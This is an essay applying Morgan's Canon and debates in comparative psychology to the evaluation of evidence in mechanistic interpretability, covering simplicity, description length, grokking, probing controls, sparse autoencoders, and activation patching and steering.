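Morgan's scale ran from instinct, through intelligence, which experience can shape, to reason. Steward (2018), in *Morgan's Canon*, suggests that a process is lower if it implies fewer other abilities, adapts less well when circumstances change, and applies to a narrower domain. By these criteria, a lookup table is lower than the school addition algorithm, and a minimal explanation generally posits a lower process than a rich one.

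All three levels of Morgan's scale are psychological, but later psychologists often took the Canon to favour explanations that don't mention the mind. Steward argues that this reading would let us replace psychological explanations even where they are clearly right. We can always describe a commuter's movements in terms of her motor cortex and muscles, and nobody thinks this makes it wrong to say that she is going to work to earn money. People make a similar mistake, the Re-description Fallacy, when they offer "it only multiplies matrices" as the minimal explanation of what a language model does.

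### Evidence from inside as independent evidence

Morgan later added that the Canon "by no means excludes" a higher explanation if we already have independent evidence that the animal has the higher process. For animals, that evidence has mostly come from other behaviour, but it doesn't have to. Fitzpatrick counts any information that bears on a psychological hypothesis as evidence.

*Simple minds* (Heyes, 2012) describes how psychologists have used brain scans in this way to study associative learning, in which an animal or person learns that one event goes with another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. In most models of associative learning, the learner adjusts an association whenever an outcome differs from the prediction. If activity in part of the brain tracks the size of this error, and a model based on the error fits better than the alternatives, that is evidence that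 associative learning is guiding the person's decisions. In these studies of humans, the brain scans supported the lower process.

Evidence from inside a neural network could meet Morgan's condition very well. The table and the school algorithm predict the same two-digit sums, but only the algorithm implies that the network contains a carry. If holding the carry at zero produced the errors that the algorithm predicts, those errors would be evidence independent of the correct answers, which both explanations already account for.

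Evidence from inside a model isn't automatically independent, though. If researchers search for the smallest circuit that reproduces a model's answers and cite the match as support for their explanation, they have used the same behaviour twice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. Only explanatory faithfulness would satisfy Morgan's condition here.

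Morgan also thought that once we know an animal has both a higher and a lower process, it matters little which one produced a particular action. It matters more for a network that has both, as the one that learned modular addition did for part of its training. Evidence that a model can carry digits when adding makes it more likely that it did so for a given sum, but it could still have looked up the answer.

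### Four kinds of simplicity

Defenders of the Canon often present it as a case of Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not posit more entities than we need. Heyes points out that the razor concerns how many things an explanation posits, while the Canon concerns what kind of things they are. At least four things can be simple or complex, and which of the two explanations of addition counts as simpler depends on which of them we compare.

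| What is simple | Lookup table | School algorithm | Which is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| The psychological process | Recalls a stored answer | Applies a rule column by column | The table |
| The entities posited | 8,100 entries of one kind | 100 digit sums, a carry and a few steps | The algorithm by number, the table by kind |
| The description of the mechanism | Grows with every sum | Stays the same length | The algorithm, once there are enough sums |
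| The learning history | Training must have included every sum | Training needs only enough examples to teach the method | Usually the algorithm |

Steward takes a similar example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In one sense, the simplest way to play noughts and crosses is to memorise every possible game. Nobody plays like that, and it would be unwise to program a computer to do so, because a few rules work equally well and need less computing.

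Fitzpatrick notes that explaining an animal's behaviour by associative learning may require more assumptions about its past experience than explaining it by a more sophisticated kind of learning. These assumptions are easy to overlook. With a language model, we can sometimes check whether the training data contained everything a lookup table would need to produce the behaviour.

The rankings also conflict in Whiten's "intervening variable" proposal. A single internal state is higher on Morgan's scale than a set of separate rules, but it needs fewer connections. Heyes reports a more general result by the philosopher Elliott Sober, who showed that a hypothesis crediting an animal with beliefs about beliefs can have fewer free parameters (quantities researchers must fit to the data) than one crediting it only with beliefs.

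Morgan did not defend the Canon on grounds of simplicity. He thought it was often simplest to explain an animal's behaviour as we would explain our own, and that this was no reason to believe the explanation. Anyone who argues from simplicity to the minimal explanation therefore has to specify which kind of simplicity they mean and why it should outweigh the others.

### The case against a default

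Fitzpatrick distinguishes several rules that are called Morgan's Canon. His Conservative Canon requires us to accept the lower explanation whenever it fits the data, whereas his Restraining Canon only forbids us to accept the higher explanation while a lower one is available.

The main objection to the Conservative Canon is that it draws a conclusion from a lack of evidence. Sober, Fodor and Fitzpatrick say that if the data fit both explanations equally well, we should suspend judgement and look for data that would separate them. Under Fitzpatrick's alternative, which he calls evidentialism, we should endorse an explanation, whether higher or lower, only if the evidence gives us reason to prefer it to its rivals.

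Steward's example is a study of infant rats, which make ultrasonic sounds when separated from the nest. Some researchers took these for cries of distress. Blumberg and colleagues proposed that the sounds were a by-product of a muscular reaction that helps blood return to the heart, and found that a drug that slows the heart both produced the sounds and increased the returning blood. They claimed that this strongly supported their hypothesis. Steward replies that the result made the physical explanation more credible but gave no reason to prefer it to distress. Similarly, showing that a set of heuristics could produce a model's answers does not show that the model uses them.

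The Restraining Canon avoids that objection because it allows us to remain undecided. Fitzpatrick criticises it for requiring evidence only for rich explanations. Psychologists once widely assumed, without enough evidence, that conditioning could explain all animal behaviour, and they too needed better experiments.

Researchers may also fail to examine an explanation they treat as the default. Those who try to rule out associative learning before crediting an animal with anything more, for example, may never ask how much associative learning can explain. Halina (2022), in *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis*, argues that a powerful form of it could account for success on standard tests of causal reasoning. The term "heuristics" could become just as broad. With no limit on their number or complexity, some set of heuristics will fit anything a model does, so the claim that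 it uses heuristics predicts nothing. To test that claim, researchers have to specify the heuristics, as McCoy and colleagues did with word overlap.

Some psychologists defend defaults by comparing them to null hypotheses in statistics, which researchers keep until the data count strongly enough against them. In *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology*, Dacey argues that the comparison fails. A statistical null hypothesis specifies how a measured quantity will be distributed, while a model of an animal's mind is usually compatible with many distributions. Suppose a researcher tests a language model on 100 sums that its developers left out of training, with the null hypothesis that it is guessing. If it gets 60 right, she can reject both the null hypothesis and a pure lookup table, but not a table that generalises a little, like the translation system that handled "kitty"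 because it knew "kitten". If it gets only one right, she still hasn't shown that it uses a table, because a general algorithm might have failed if the format was unfamiliar.

Dacey also objects to choosing the default case by case from existing evidence. This would be better than always favouring the lower explanation, but the favoured explanation would get the same privileged status whether it was slightly or far ahead. It is better to start from the actual odds. These can favour the minimal explanation before any experiment is run. Fitzpatrick accepts, for example, that fruit flies' brains are probably too small for them to reason about their own mental states. The odds can also favour a richer explanation, as when a lookup table would be too large to fit in the network.

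Defaults also affect which experiments people think worth doing. Karl von Frisch spent decades establishing that honeybees use a dance to tell each other where food is, although a lower explanation was available throughout, that bees simply followed the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that nobody would have discovered the dance's meaning if von Frisch had accepted the lower explanation at the start. But simplicity may still be useful for generating hypotheses, and *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealisation* argues that psychologists use it for this as well as for choosing between existing ones.

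### The case for caution

Heyes makes a good case for always taking the lower explanation seriously. Horner and colleagues had let chimpanzees choose between tokens of two colours. One colour earned the chooser a piece of banana, and the other earned a piece each for her and a partner in the next enclosure. The chimpanzees chose the shared reward more often, and the researchers concluded that the animals were sensitive to others' needs.

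Heyes noticed that the banana came wrapped in noisy paper. A chimpanzee would hear rustling just before she ate, and could come to like the sound through Pavlovian conditioning. Choosing the shared reward produced the rustle twice, once from each enclosure, so she might have chosen it for the extra sound. With no partner present there was no second rustle, and the chimpanzees chose at random, as this explanation also predicts. Wrapping the partner's banana in something silent would easily distinguish the two explanations.

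Heyes argues that researchers should always consider associative learning as a possible explanation, because they have found it in every major group of vertebrates, in several groups of invertebrates, and in complex human decisions. But she explicitly rejects making it the default. She thinks researchers should spell out both the associative explanation and the alternative in enough detail to test them against each other. Similarly, a study that credits a language model with planning, for example, should name the heuristics most likely to produce the same outputs and report the results of testing for them.

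Curry (2023) argues in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* that rich explanations need special care because people readily attribute purposes even to moving triangles on a screen, and scientific training doesn't remove the tendency. Curry argues that Morgan only wanted researchers to consider other interpretations before accepting the obvious, usually human-like one. Piping plovers, for instance, seem to trick predators by pretending to have a broken wing, but they do this whether or not there are eggs or chicks to protect. The bias towards human-like interpretations is likely to be at least as strong with systems that talk like us. Steward and Fitzpatrick reply that researchers should correct a bias by checking the evidence, and that an opposite bias only adds a second source of error.

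Another argument for caution is that some mistakes do more harm than others. Voudouris and colleagues describe cases where people overestimate models and cases where they underestimate them. Image classifiers can seem to recognise objects as people do, until a change too small for a person to notice ruins their accuracy. Language models can seem unable to handle large numbers when part of the problem is how the text is split into tokens.

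Suppose we have to decide whether to rely on a model outside the range where we have tested it. Let $p$ be the probability that the rich explanation is true, $C_1$ the cost of relying on the model if it is false, and $C_2$ the cost of not relying on the model if it is true. Relying on the model has the lower expected cost if

$$(1-p)\,C_1 < p\,C_2, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p > \frac{C_1}{C_1+C_2}$$

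If a hospital is considering a model for adding up drug doses, and a wrong total is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary manual check, it should rely on the model only if $p$ is above 0.99. It can follow this policy and still think the rich explanation is probably true. The harm a wrong total would do justifies caution, but it isn't evidence that the model uses a table.

A general preference for minimal explanations would not be reliably cautious. Suppose a model has found security flaws in some familiar programs, and its developer must decide whether to restrict access. The dangerous mistake would be to assume that the model only recognised a few known patterns when it can in fact find flaws in any program, so the cautious policy is to plan for the rich explanation.

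### Counting bits

Of the four kinds of simplicity, the length of a description is the easiest to make precise. The minimum description length principle recommends the hypothesis $H$ that allows the shortest complete description of the data $D$:

$$L(H) + L(D\mid H)$$

The first term is the length of the hypothesis in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to specify the data given the hypothesis. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking out one of $N$ equally likely possibilities takes $\log_2 N$ bits.

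Suppose the pairs of two-digit numbers are given in a fixed order and we only have to describe their sums. The sums range from 20 to 198, which makes 179 possibilities, so each entry in a table takes $\log_2 179 \approx 7.5$ bits. The whole table of 8,100 sums takes about 60,600 bits. Assume, for illustration, that a description of the school algorithm takes 1,000 bits. The table is then shorter for up to 133 sums, which take about 995 bits, and the algorithm is shorter for any larger number. For all 8,100 sums, the algorithm is about 60 times shorter.

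The pair of heuristics from the first section takes far fewer bits to describe than the table, but more than our assumed algorithm. The last-digit rule needs an entry for each of 100 pairs of digits, at 3.3 bits each. The size rule needs an entry for each of 324 pairs of bands, and each entry takes 5.1 bits because there are 35 possible ranges for the total. Together the two rules take about 2,000 bits, plus some instructions for combining them.

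So far the data have been the correct sums, but to explain a model we have to describe what it actually outputs, including its mistakes. Suppose it gets 100 of the 8,100 sums wrong. The algorithm predicts none of these errors, so we must list them as exceptions, each taking about 13 bits to identify the sum and 7.5 to give the model's answer. This adds about 2,050 bits, for a total of 3,050. If a slightly faulty version of the two heuristics takes 2,500 bits and predicts every error, it is the shorter description. Description length therefore does not inherently favour rich or minimal explanations.

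The bit counts depend on the coding language. In a language with a 10-bit instruction for addition, the algorithm would be shorter than the table from the second sum onwards. In a language so badly suited to arithmetic that the algorithm took 70,000 bits, the table would be shorter even for all 8,100 sums. A standard theorem limits this dependence. The shortest descriptions of the same data in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. If we kept adding sums with longer and longer numbers, the algorithm would eventually be shorter in all such languages. But the theorem puts no limit on how large the constant is, so for a fixed set of 8,100 sums, the choice of language could reverse the ranking.

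Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, argues that language dependence affects any account of how to draw conclusions from evidence, including informal ones. Saul Kripke's invented operation "quus" illustrates the problem. It gives the same results as addition for small numbers and 5 for everything else. We would describe quus as addition with an exception, but in a language where quus is basic, addition would need the extra clause.

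For a neural network, it seems natural to measure simplicity in a language based on the operations the network can easily perform. The clock and pizza networks suggest that these operations matter, since the type of attention affected which algorithm a network learned. We would still have to choose what to count, such as components or the bits needed to specify their weights, and requiring a small number of components may not single out one circuit.

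Even in a perfect coding language, the shortest description of a model's answers may not describe the mechanism that produced them. An engineer could store all 8,100 sums in a chip's memory, and the addition algorithm would still be the shortest description of the chip's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat good explanations as a kind of compression, but note that a compressed file doesn't necessarily help anyone understand the original. Description length is evidence about a mechanism only if the process that produced the mechanism tends to produce ones with short descriptions.

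### Does training favour compact solutions?

Varma and colleagues argued in *Explaining Grokking through Circuit Efficiency* (2023) that training sometimes does favour general solutions for a reason of this sort. Grokking is the delayed jump in accuracy on held-back examples that Nanda and colleagues observed in modular addition. Training in such experiments typically minimises

$$\text{error on the training examples} + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

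where $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on them. The error term keeps falling as the right answer's score moves further ahead of the others, even after the network has every training example right. A network can increase this lead by making its weights larger, but then it incurs a larger penalty. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it achieves a large lead with small weights.

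A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows because it has more to store, while a general circuit stays as efficient because the same computation handles every example. Memorising should therefore be more efficient below some critical training set size, and the general circuit more efficient above it. The general circuit takes longer to learn, so with a large enough training set the network memorises first and switches later.

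This account made the surprising prediction that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if researchers continue to train it on a set smaller than the critical size. Varma and colleagues tried this, and the network lost its accuracy on held-out examples. They also found that networks trained on sets close to the critical size could end up with only partial accuracy on such examples. These results are good evidence for the account in small networks.

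The critical size resembles the 133 sums at which the algorithm became the shorter description. In both cases, memorising requires more with each example, while a general method requires a roughly fixed amount. But that amount is measured in weight size in one case and bits in the other, and the circuit with the smallest weights need not have the shortest description.

Prieto and colleagues showed in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) that networks can grok without any penalty on their weights. Without one, the scores usually grew so large that rounding errors in the softmax function stopped the network from learning. When they changed the function to prevent these errors, the networks generalised. Grokking therefore doesn't require an explicit penalty, although training might still favour efficient circuits in some other way.

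Large language models also have far more room for memorised answers than these small networks. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. With increasing amounts of training data, the models memorised until they reached capacity, then memorised less about individual examples as they began to generalise. At 3.6 bits per weight, our table of 60,600 bits would take about 17,000 weights, a tiny fraction of Llama3-8B's eight billion. The model has much else to store, but the table's size alone would not force it to learn an algorithm.

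Pressure against memorising also does not necessarily produce the richest alternative. The last-digit and size rules would generalise perfectly to unseen two-digit sums. If these heuristics needed smaller weights than carrying does, the efficiency account would lead us to expect the network to learn them, and we would not expect further training on two-digit sums, however long, to replace them.

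## What does finding information inside a model show?

One way to tell the school algorithm from the last-digit and size rules is to look for a carry in a network's activations, since only the school algorithm computes one. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off activations. Researchers have used probes to recover parts of speech, the state of a game board, and whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in some form, but not that the network computed or uses it.

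### How a probe works

To probe for the carry, a researcher might run the network on 6,000 of the 8,100 two-digit sums and record the activations $h$ at the "=" sign after some layer. She labels each sum according to whether it needs a carry. A linear probe then estimates

$$P(\text{carry}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to fit the 6,000 labels and leaves the network itself unchanged. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on the other 2,100 sums. Always answering "no carry" would score about 55 per cent.

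If the probe scores 97 per cent, the network may be using a carry to produce its answers, or it may contain the information without using it. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone using the map to find a street doesn't use that information.

Third, the probe may compute the carry itself. A network that used the last-digit rule would need both last digits at the "=" sign. If its activations encoded the digits as amounts along two directions, a linear probe could add the amounts and output "carry" whenever the total exceeded 9.5. The probe would be right every time, even though the network never carries. High accuracy therefore cannot show whether the network uses the school algorithm or the two rules.

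Measuring the amount of information doesn't help. Yetman defines the information that one variable $X$ carries about another, $Y$, as the reduction in uncertainty

$$I(X,Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a value. Whether a random two-digit sum needs a carry has an entropy of 0.99 bits. The tokens 47 and 38 settle the matter completely, so the input already contains all 0.99 bits before the first layer has done anything. Later layers can only make the information easier to read.

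### Control tasks

Researchers can check how much a probe learns by itself by giving it a task that the network cannot have helped with. Hewitt and Liang did this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) for probes that used activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. Such a probe could succeed by recognising words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes a probe that learns to label "walk" a verb without using the word's role in the sentence.

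Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{task accuracy}-\text{control accuracy}$$

and compared linear probes with MLPs, which are more flexible:

| Probe | Task accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
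|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Their accuracy on the real task is almost identical, but the large MLP is nearly as accurate on the control task, where the labels are meaningless. On a second task, identifying which word each word depends on grammatically, it did slightly better on the control (93.0 per cent) than on the real labels (92.3). With default settings, the simplest type of probe scored lower on those real labels (89.0), so a simple probe may miss information that the network encodes in a more complicated way.

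A control for the carry could give each of the 100 pairs of last digits a random label, "yes" for 45 of them and "no" for 55, to match the real proportions. Each pair occurs in 81 sums, so a probe can memorise the pair's label from some of those sums and apply it to the rest. Suppose probe A scores 97 per cent on the real carry and 92 per cent on the control, while probe B scores 95 and 70. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 5 points for probe A and 25 for probe B.

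Probe A can learn almost any table of digit pairs from these activations, so it would probably have scored about 97 per cent even if they contained nothing about the sum except the last digits. Probe B is poor at learning arbitrary tables, so its score of 95 per cent indicates that these activations make the carry much easier to read than a random label. Probe B's result is therefore better evidence about the network, despite its lower accuracy.

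High selectivity makes memorising an unlikely explanation, but the probe could still have done an easy calculation. The probe that added two digits, for example, would be highly selective. If we plot the 100 digit pairs on a grid, one straight line separates those that need a carry from those that don't, while no straight line could separate most random labellings. High selectivity therefore isn't conclusive, although Barez and colleagues take it to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the property.

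Critics have also questioned what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random tags do not resemble language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but its control tag never varies. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method in which the model itself produces the label in response to a learned prompt. The method scored 74.48 per cent on the control, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy is due to the probe alone, since activations that identify a word also make it easier to look up the word's random tag.

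A good control should target the shortcut most likely to be available. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will produce a successful answer when inserted elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes, on two models with seven to eight billion weights, beat this control, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

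The obvious shortcut for predicting the carry is to use the last digits of the two numbers being added. *Conditional probing* (2021) proposes measuring how much activations improve predictions over a baseline, which here could be those digits. But a linear probe given the digits would get every carry right, so the activations would not improve its predictions, even in a network that does compute the carry.

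### Description length and untrained networks

Voita and Titov's method takes into account how hard a probe has to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels. They ask how many bits Alice must send for Bob to recover the labels. This is the minimum description length principle again, with the probe as the hypothesis:

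$$L(\text{probe})+L(\text{labels}\mid\text{probe, activations})$$

If the probe gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a label that the probe predicts correctly with high confidence takes almost none. Alice can also avoid sending the probe. She sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels uncompressed. Both sides train the same probe on these labels, use it to encode and decode the next batch, and retrain it as more labels arrive. With this method, the code is short when a probe can learn the property from few examples.

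For ELMo's first layer, a large MLP probe scored 97.5 per cent on real parts of speech and 91.9 per cent on random tags. The code lengths differed much more, at 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. Voita and Titov also trained probes that began with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, using a method that removes unnecessary neurons. The probes kept a few dozen neurons per layer for real tags and more than 250 for random tags.

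Description length was also more stable than accuracy. On ELMo's word embeddings, before the network had used any context, the probe did better on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7), but the code for the random tags was still longer. Across ten probe designs, accuracy gave the wrong ranking of the two tasks in eight and description length in none. Description length is a better measure of how accessible a property is, but it wouldn't expose the probe that adds two digits, because that probe has a very short description.

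Another control uses the same labels but an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.6 per cent accuracy from ELMo's second layer, and with 96.3 per cent from a version whose layers above the embeddings were untrained. The untrained layers still gave different words different activations and mixed in information from neighbouring words, so the probe could learn which activations went with which part of speech. Selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one, which suggests that the probe relied less on recognising individual words when it used the trained layer.

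Voita and Titov made a similar comparison on another set of sentences. Part-of-speech labels took 483 kilobits to encode given the embeddings alone, 273 given an untrained layer and 209 given the trained first layer. The untrained layer's random mixing therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the saving. If labels take fewer bits to encode with a trained network than with an untrained one, training has made the property easier to read, perhaps only as a by-product of learning something else.

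### When does information become a representation?

On some philosophical accounts, a thing represents whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if such an account is right, probes already show that language models represent the world. But nothing in smoke uses the information about fire, and the input tokens 47 and 38 would also count as representing the carry in their sum.

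Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three more demanding conditions, intended as building blocks for a theory rather than a definition. A pattern of activations represents a property if

- it carries information about the property,
- the system uses that information to perform its task, and
- it could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

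Misrepresentation matters because representations should help to explain failures as well as successes. In one of Harding's invented examples, BERT wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb, which requires some state in BERT that leads the later layers to process the noun as a verb. Similarly, a network that used the school algorithm might print 75 for 47 + 38 because its carry state wrongly indicated that there was nothing to carry.

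On its own, a probe can establish only the first condition, though it can offer hints about the third. If the carry probe outputs "no carry" exactly when the network's answers are ten too low, the network may well be misrepresenting the carry. But the activations may instead be unusual in a way that causes errors in both the probe and the later layers. To find out, a researcher would have to correct the state and see whether the answer changed to 85. Establishing the second condition also requires intervening, because a probe's accuracy depends only on the activations it reads, not on what later layers do with them.

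### Standards for belief

Researchers have also trained probes to tell whether a model represents a statement as true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for treating the internal state a probe detects as belief-like, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. The state should be accurate on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. It should be coherent, so that if it represents "Paris is in France" as true, it represents "Paris is not in France" as false. It should be uniform, so that the same way of reading it works for statements about cities and statements about numbers. Finally, the model should use it to produce its output.

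Accuracy alone is weak evidence that a probe has found truth, because many other properties coincide with truth on any practical set of test sentences. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true statements from false ones very well, but their data contained no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein showed that the probes had not found truth by adding sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". Accuracy on one set of common facts then fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences.

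Negations are easy to add, but other confounds are harder to remove. To score a probe's accuracy, researchers need statements whose truth is settled, and these also tend to be widely accepted and easy to check online. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state should not indicate that it is both even and odd. Burns and colleagues trained probes on coherence instead of accuracy, and Herrmann and Levinstein found that these probes were fragile too. A state that tracked what most Westerners believe could also be almost as coherent as one that tracked truth.

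Given a wide enough range of sentences, a probe can provide evidence of accuracy, coherence and uniformity without any intervention. It cannot show use, because a state could meet the first three standards without influencing what the model writes. Such a state would do little to explain why the model answered as it did.

### Features found without labels

A probe finds only what researchers have thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activations into parts without labels. It approximates each activation vector $x$ as

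$$x\approx\sum_j z_j d_j$$

where the directions $d_j$ come from a long learned list and only a few of the amounts $z_j$ are above zero for any one input. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list might have 73,728 directions, although each vector contains only 2,304 numbers. Researchers then ask a language model to describe what the texts that activate a direction have in common. If another model can use the description to predict which further texts will activate it, the direction gets a high interpretability score.

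An autoencoder is trained without labels, so it can't memorise them as a probe can. But the structure it finds could still come from the text rather than from anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. In the larger models, with up to 6.9 billion weights, the interpretability scores were often similar for trained and random networks. Scores fell to near chance when each occurrence of a token got a new random embedding. High scores therefore depended on some consistent structure in the activations, but a random network could supply it.

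Suppose the embeddings are already sparse sums of features, $x=Dz$. Multiplying by any random matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$, which has the same few nonzero coefficients $z$ along new directions. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation, and another is that random networks make their inputs sparser.

Heap and colleagues also found a measure that did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In random networks, directions mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens. In trained ones, the responses spread over more tokens in later layers, as we would expect if the features were becoming more abstract. This suggests that autoencoders do find something extra in trained networks, and Heap and colleagues do not claim otherwise. But a direction that fires only on the word "cat" is very easy to describe, so it can score as well as an abstract one.

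*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, training could move each direction only slightly from its random starting point (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). This version scored about as well as ordinary autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on changing specific facts in the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

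This version was less random than it sounds, because a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to almost any other direction, which leaves plenty of room for learning. Completely fixed random directions did worse, accounting for 58 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 85 per cent for an ordinary autoencoder of the same design. They scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on changing facts, while the ordinary autoencoder scored between 0.72 and 0.74.

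The directions are learned without labels, but researchers then use labels to pick the single direction that best predicts a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measure its accuracy. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, some will fit the concept by chance. On one test, even fixed random directions did as well as learned ones at some settings.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Three of the four autoencoder designs reconstructed the data fairly well, accounting for 71 per cent of the variance, but found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features when some features were much more common than others. The researchers present their findings as a criticism of the tests rather than of sparse autoencoders in general.

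The fact-changing test is closer to Harding's second condition because it intervenes on the model. For example, researchers try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. They train a filter to choose which of the autoencoder's amounts to swap with those for Tokyo. Because there are so many directions, a trained filter can find a useful combination even among random ones, so a successful change does not by itself show that any single direction is a unit the network itself uses.

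## What does changing a model's internal state show?

Researchers test whether a network uses the information that a probe finds by changing an activation while the network is running and recording what happens to the output. They can remove a component's contribution (ablation), replace an activation with one from another input (activation patching), or push activations in a chosen direction (steering). Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, and patching can test either necessity or sufficiency. Steering tests only whether a researcher can control the output.

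### Ablation

A researcher ablates an attention head by running the network on a prompt, replacing the head's output with zeros or another uninformative value, and letting the later layers run on the result. If the model then gets 47 + 38 wrong, the head's output was necessary for the right answer, at least on that prompt and with that replacement.

A component may be necessary only because it carries basic information about the prompt. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) discuss a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations encode that the text is in English, that the sentence states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and losing any of this could spoil the answer. Similarly, a head might encode only that the prompt is a sum. Removing it would ruin the answer whether the network used the school algorithm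 or the last-digit and size rules, so the failure would not favour either explanation.

### Activation patching

Patching is more selective, because the researcher chooses how two prompts differ. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the network processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the altered run, it processes "The Louvre is in", and she saves those activations too.
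3. In the patched run, it processes one of the two prompts again, but she overwrites a chosen activation with the one saved from the other prompt.

She then measures how much the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" have changed. Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is, so swapping activations that encode only the language or the type of sentence should change very little. To find where the model represents the language, she could use an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt instead.

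Putting an altered activation into the clean run tests necessity. If the model stops answering "Rome", it needed the original activation. Putting a clean activation into the altered run tests sufficiency, meaning whether that activation can restore "Rome" when everything else comes from the Louvre prompt.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give conflicting results. Suppose a component produces the right answer using inputs from two other components, A and B, and the altered prompt disrupts both.

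| What the right answer requires | Altered value of A in the clean run | Clean value of A in the altered run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Breaks the behaviour | Has no effect |
| Either A or B | Has no effect | Restores the behaviour |

If two attention heads in a network each calculated the carry, and either was enough on its own, a researcher who disabled one head at a time would miss both.

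A component can also be sufficient to restore an answer without being the whole mechanism. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented examples, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by predicting "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved activation already includes the head's effect. In the extreme case, restoring the entire residual stream after the last layer always restores the answer but doesn't show how the network reached it.

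### Steering

To steer a model towards formal writing, a researcher might average its activations on formal prompts, subtract the average on informal ones, and add the resulting vector $v$ to the activation $h$ while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the text becomes more formal as $\alpha$ increases, the researcher can control formality with $v$. She hasn't shown that $v$ is necessary, because she hasn't removed anything the model normally uses. She also hasn't shown that a state the model normally reaches is sufficient, because $h'$ may be unlike any activation the model would produce by itself. The model may normally control formality in a different way.

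Different vectors can also have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the approximation that steering changes the logits by $\alpha Jv$, where the matrix $J$ describes how sensitive each logit is to each number in $h$. If there is a vector $v_0$ for which $Jv_0=0$, then

$$J(v+v_0)=Jv$$

The vectors $v$ and $v+v_0$ point in different directions, but to this approximation they steer the model identically. Successful steering therefore cannot show which of them the model uses, if it uses either.

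Their experiments are less convincing than this argument. They steered two models with $v$ and with $v$ plus a random vector at right angles to it, and the results differed on average by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. They also compared $v$ with a vector extracted by another method. For sentiment in the Llama model, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54), yet the resulting texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. If one vector made the text more positive, we would expect a largely opposite one to make it more negative, so the small difference may mean that neither had much effect.

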